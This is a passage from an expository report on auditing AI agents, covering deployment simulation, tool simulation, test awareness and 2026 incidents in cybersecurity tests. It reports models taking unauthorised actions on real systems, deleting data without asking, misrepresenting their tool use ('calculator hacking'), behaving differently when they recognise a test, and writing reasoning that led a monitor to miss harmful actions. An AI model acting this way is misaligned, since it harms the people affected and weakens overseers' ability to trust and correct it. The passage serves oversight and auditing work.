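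Agents also have no standard unit for reporting failure rates, as vehicles have the mile, so the same agent can sound far safer when its failures are reported per action rather than per task. For example, an agent that takes one unauthorised action in 100,000 and needs 300 actions per task oversteps in about 0.3% of tasks.

Small changes in an agent's instructions can matter as much as a change of city does for a self-driving car. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. An operational design domain (ODD) for an agent would therefore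 have to cover the wording of its instructions, as well as its tools and permissions.

### Rerunning real conversations

OpenAI's answer to the open range of tasks is to sample them from real use. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, using only those of users who allow it. Remove account details and identifying information, keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
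2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, then have another model count each known kind, using fixed grading instructions.
4. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

Unlike off-policy evaluation, this method records the new model's own actions. But the old model helped produce each conversation, and the user never replies to the new response, so the test is open-loop, like a replayed drive. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

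In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI applied deployment simulation to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The method also predicted large changes better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Among 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by at least half, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the usual test in 7, about the number expected by chance.

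The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and varied widely in quality. These four show the range, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and a behaviour that was forecast to fall tripled instead.

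Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, but for only 3 of the other 9. An auditor can't use this distinction before release, because nobody knows then which rates will change that much. The forecasts also weren't made entirely in advance. The researchers registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the method and registered new forecasts about six weeks later, before they looked at the results. An auditor should insist on forecasts that a company registers before release and can't revise.

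Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues showed this by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would have reproduced the known rates. Without the simulation's errors, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software that serves users, which they have since corrected. An auditor can ask for the same check before any release, since it needs only the current model and its own records.

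### Simulating an agent's tools

Rerunning an agent's work is harder, because a new model might delete real files or send real messages. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a test on internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a judging model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

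OpenAI reran 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the two counts are treated as independent, the true reduction could be between about 30% and 69%. Sol was also fairly easy to improve on, since OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

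The monitor flagged neither model at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. With no cases in 54,218 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor would have caught any that occurred.

### When the system recognises the test

A robotaxi's software doesn't normally drive differently because an examiner is watching, though Volkswagen's engineers programmed some diesels to detect emissions tests. Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the share of runs in which one model's reasoning showed awareness of a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

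Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of runs from conventional tests. The conventional tests contained more clues, many of them obvious, such as exam-style questions.

The advantage was smaller for Astra's coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. If test recognition in those runs explained the whole difference, Astra must have avoided 39 severe actions in about 5,200 tasks, roughly twelve times its overall rate. That seems unlikely, but a model may also recognise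 a test without saying so in its reasoning. This possibility is harder to rule out because OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

Test awareness was a larger problem for conventional tests of Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found written signs of it in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

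### What samples of past use leave out

If a release gives an agent access to a bank account for the first time, past conversations contain no payments to rerun. As with driving logs, a larger sample of old records won't supply the missing cases.

**New or excluded users.** The ChatGPT sample omitted business accounts, other companies' products built on the models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let their data be used. The rates found in the sample may not apply to any of these. OpenAI likewise presents Astra's results as evidence about how its own staff use the system, more than about how customers do.

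**Rare severe acts.** OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If an agent does something catastrophic in one task in 10 million, a sample of a million tasks has about a 10% chance of including a case, but a service that handles 10 million tasks a day would average one a day. Importance sampling could help, but only with dangerous behaviour that the old records can trigger.

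The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had little testing. Williams and colleagues found that it would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model was released. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period.

Long tasks can also produce failures that short ones don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

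OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations with outsiders, so Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of older models agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. The method is useful for a rough independent check of a chatbot, but it hasn't been shown to work for agents.

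### The 2026 incidents during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access and were in a simulation. But a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models acted on real outside systems without permission.

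Here, models treated real systems as part of a test and behaved worse, whereas the usual concern is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Anthropic found no single cause but suggests that training may have contributed. Many of its practice tasks take place in simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever the evidence is unclear, because that was usually right in training.

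Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic then showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to judge the evidence real. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but still assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not predict misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. The audits also failed to guide an important choice between two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had trained on tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate barrier. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within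 the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

The company has since added simulated versions of the incidents to its tests. In one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These figures aren't failure rates in real use, because the program running the test tries to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated some part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. Such a test can't show whether the model would have stopped if the systems had been real.

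The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs after they finish, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the activity as a permitted simulation. An auditor should therefore test a monitor with and without the agent's reasoning.

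### Auditing agents after release

Because tests before release miss so much, Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors keep estimating the risk that a deployed system breaks a stated rule. They note that safety is harder to audit this way than fairness, because fairness has some numerical legal standards while safety has few agreed specifications.

For an agent, the rule might be that fewer than one task in 10,000 includes a severe unauthorised action. An auditor who reviews 30,000 random tasks and finds no such action can be 95% confident that the agent meets the rule. If the monitor that screens the tasks catches only half of these actions, the auditor needs 60,000 tasks in which it finds none. After a change to the model or its tools, the auditor usually has to start the count again, as with new driving software.

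Users' reactions can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then work out what had gone wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, the model wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows, and the mistake was noticed only when the user complained about the lost data. The method is less suited to agents that work unattended for hours, because the harm may fall on someone who never sees the conversation.

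An audit also has to cover the whole system, since the same model can be harmless with one set of permissions and dangerous with another. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on auditing how the parts of AI systems work together. Nearly two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The review contrasts this with aviation, where certification requires independent auditors and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level.

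OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which gives the company a record that an auditor could sample. However, the monitor relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which has become less informative.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three of the company's own incidents and encouraged other developers to search their records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, also covered a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing.

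The first accounts were incomplete. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It found the fourth incident while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It also withdrew part of its first explanation, that the models acted as they did because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. An auditor should treat a company's first report as provisional and ask which records its search left out.

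Anthropic plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, with criteria for what it reports and when. Legal reporting duties are narrower, and it is still unclear whom the EU's duty covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the Act's definition of that term concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent that entered a company's computers without hurting anyone might not count.

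METR's investigation of the four incidents goes further than these reports. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.
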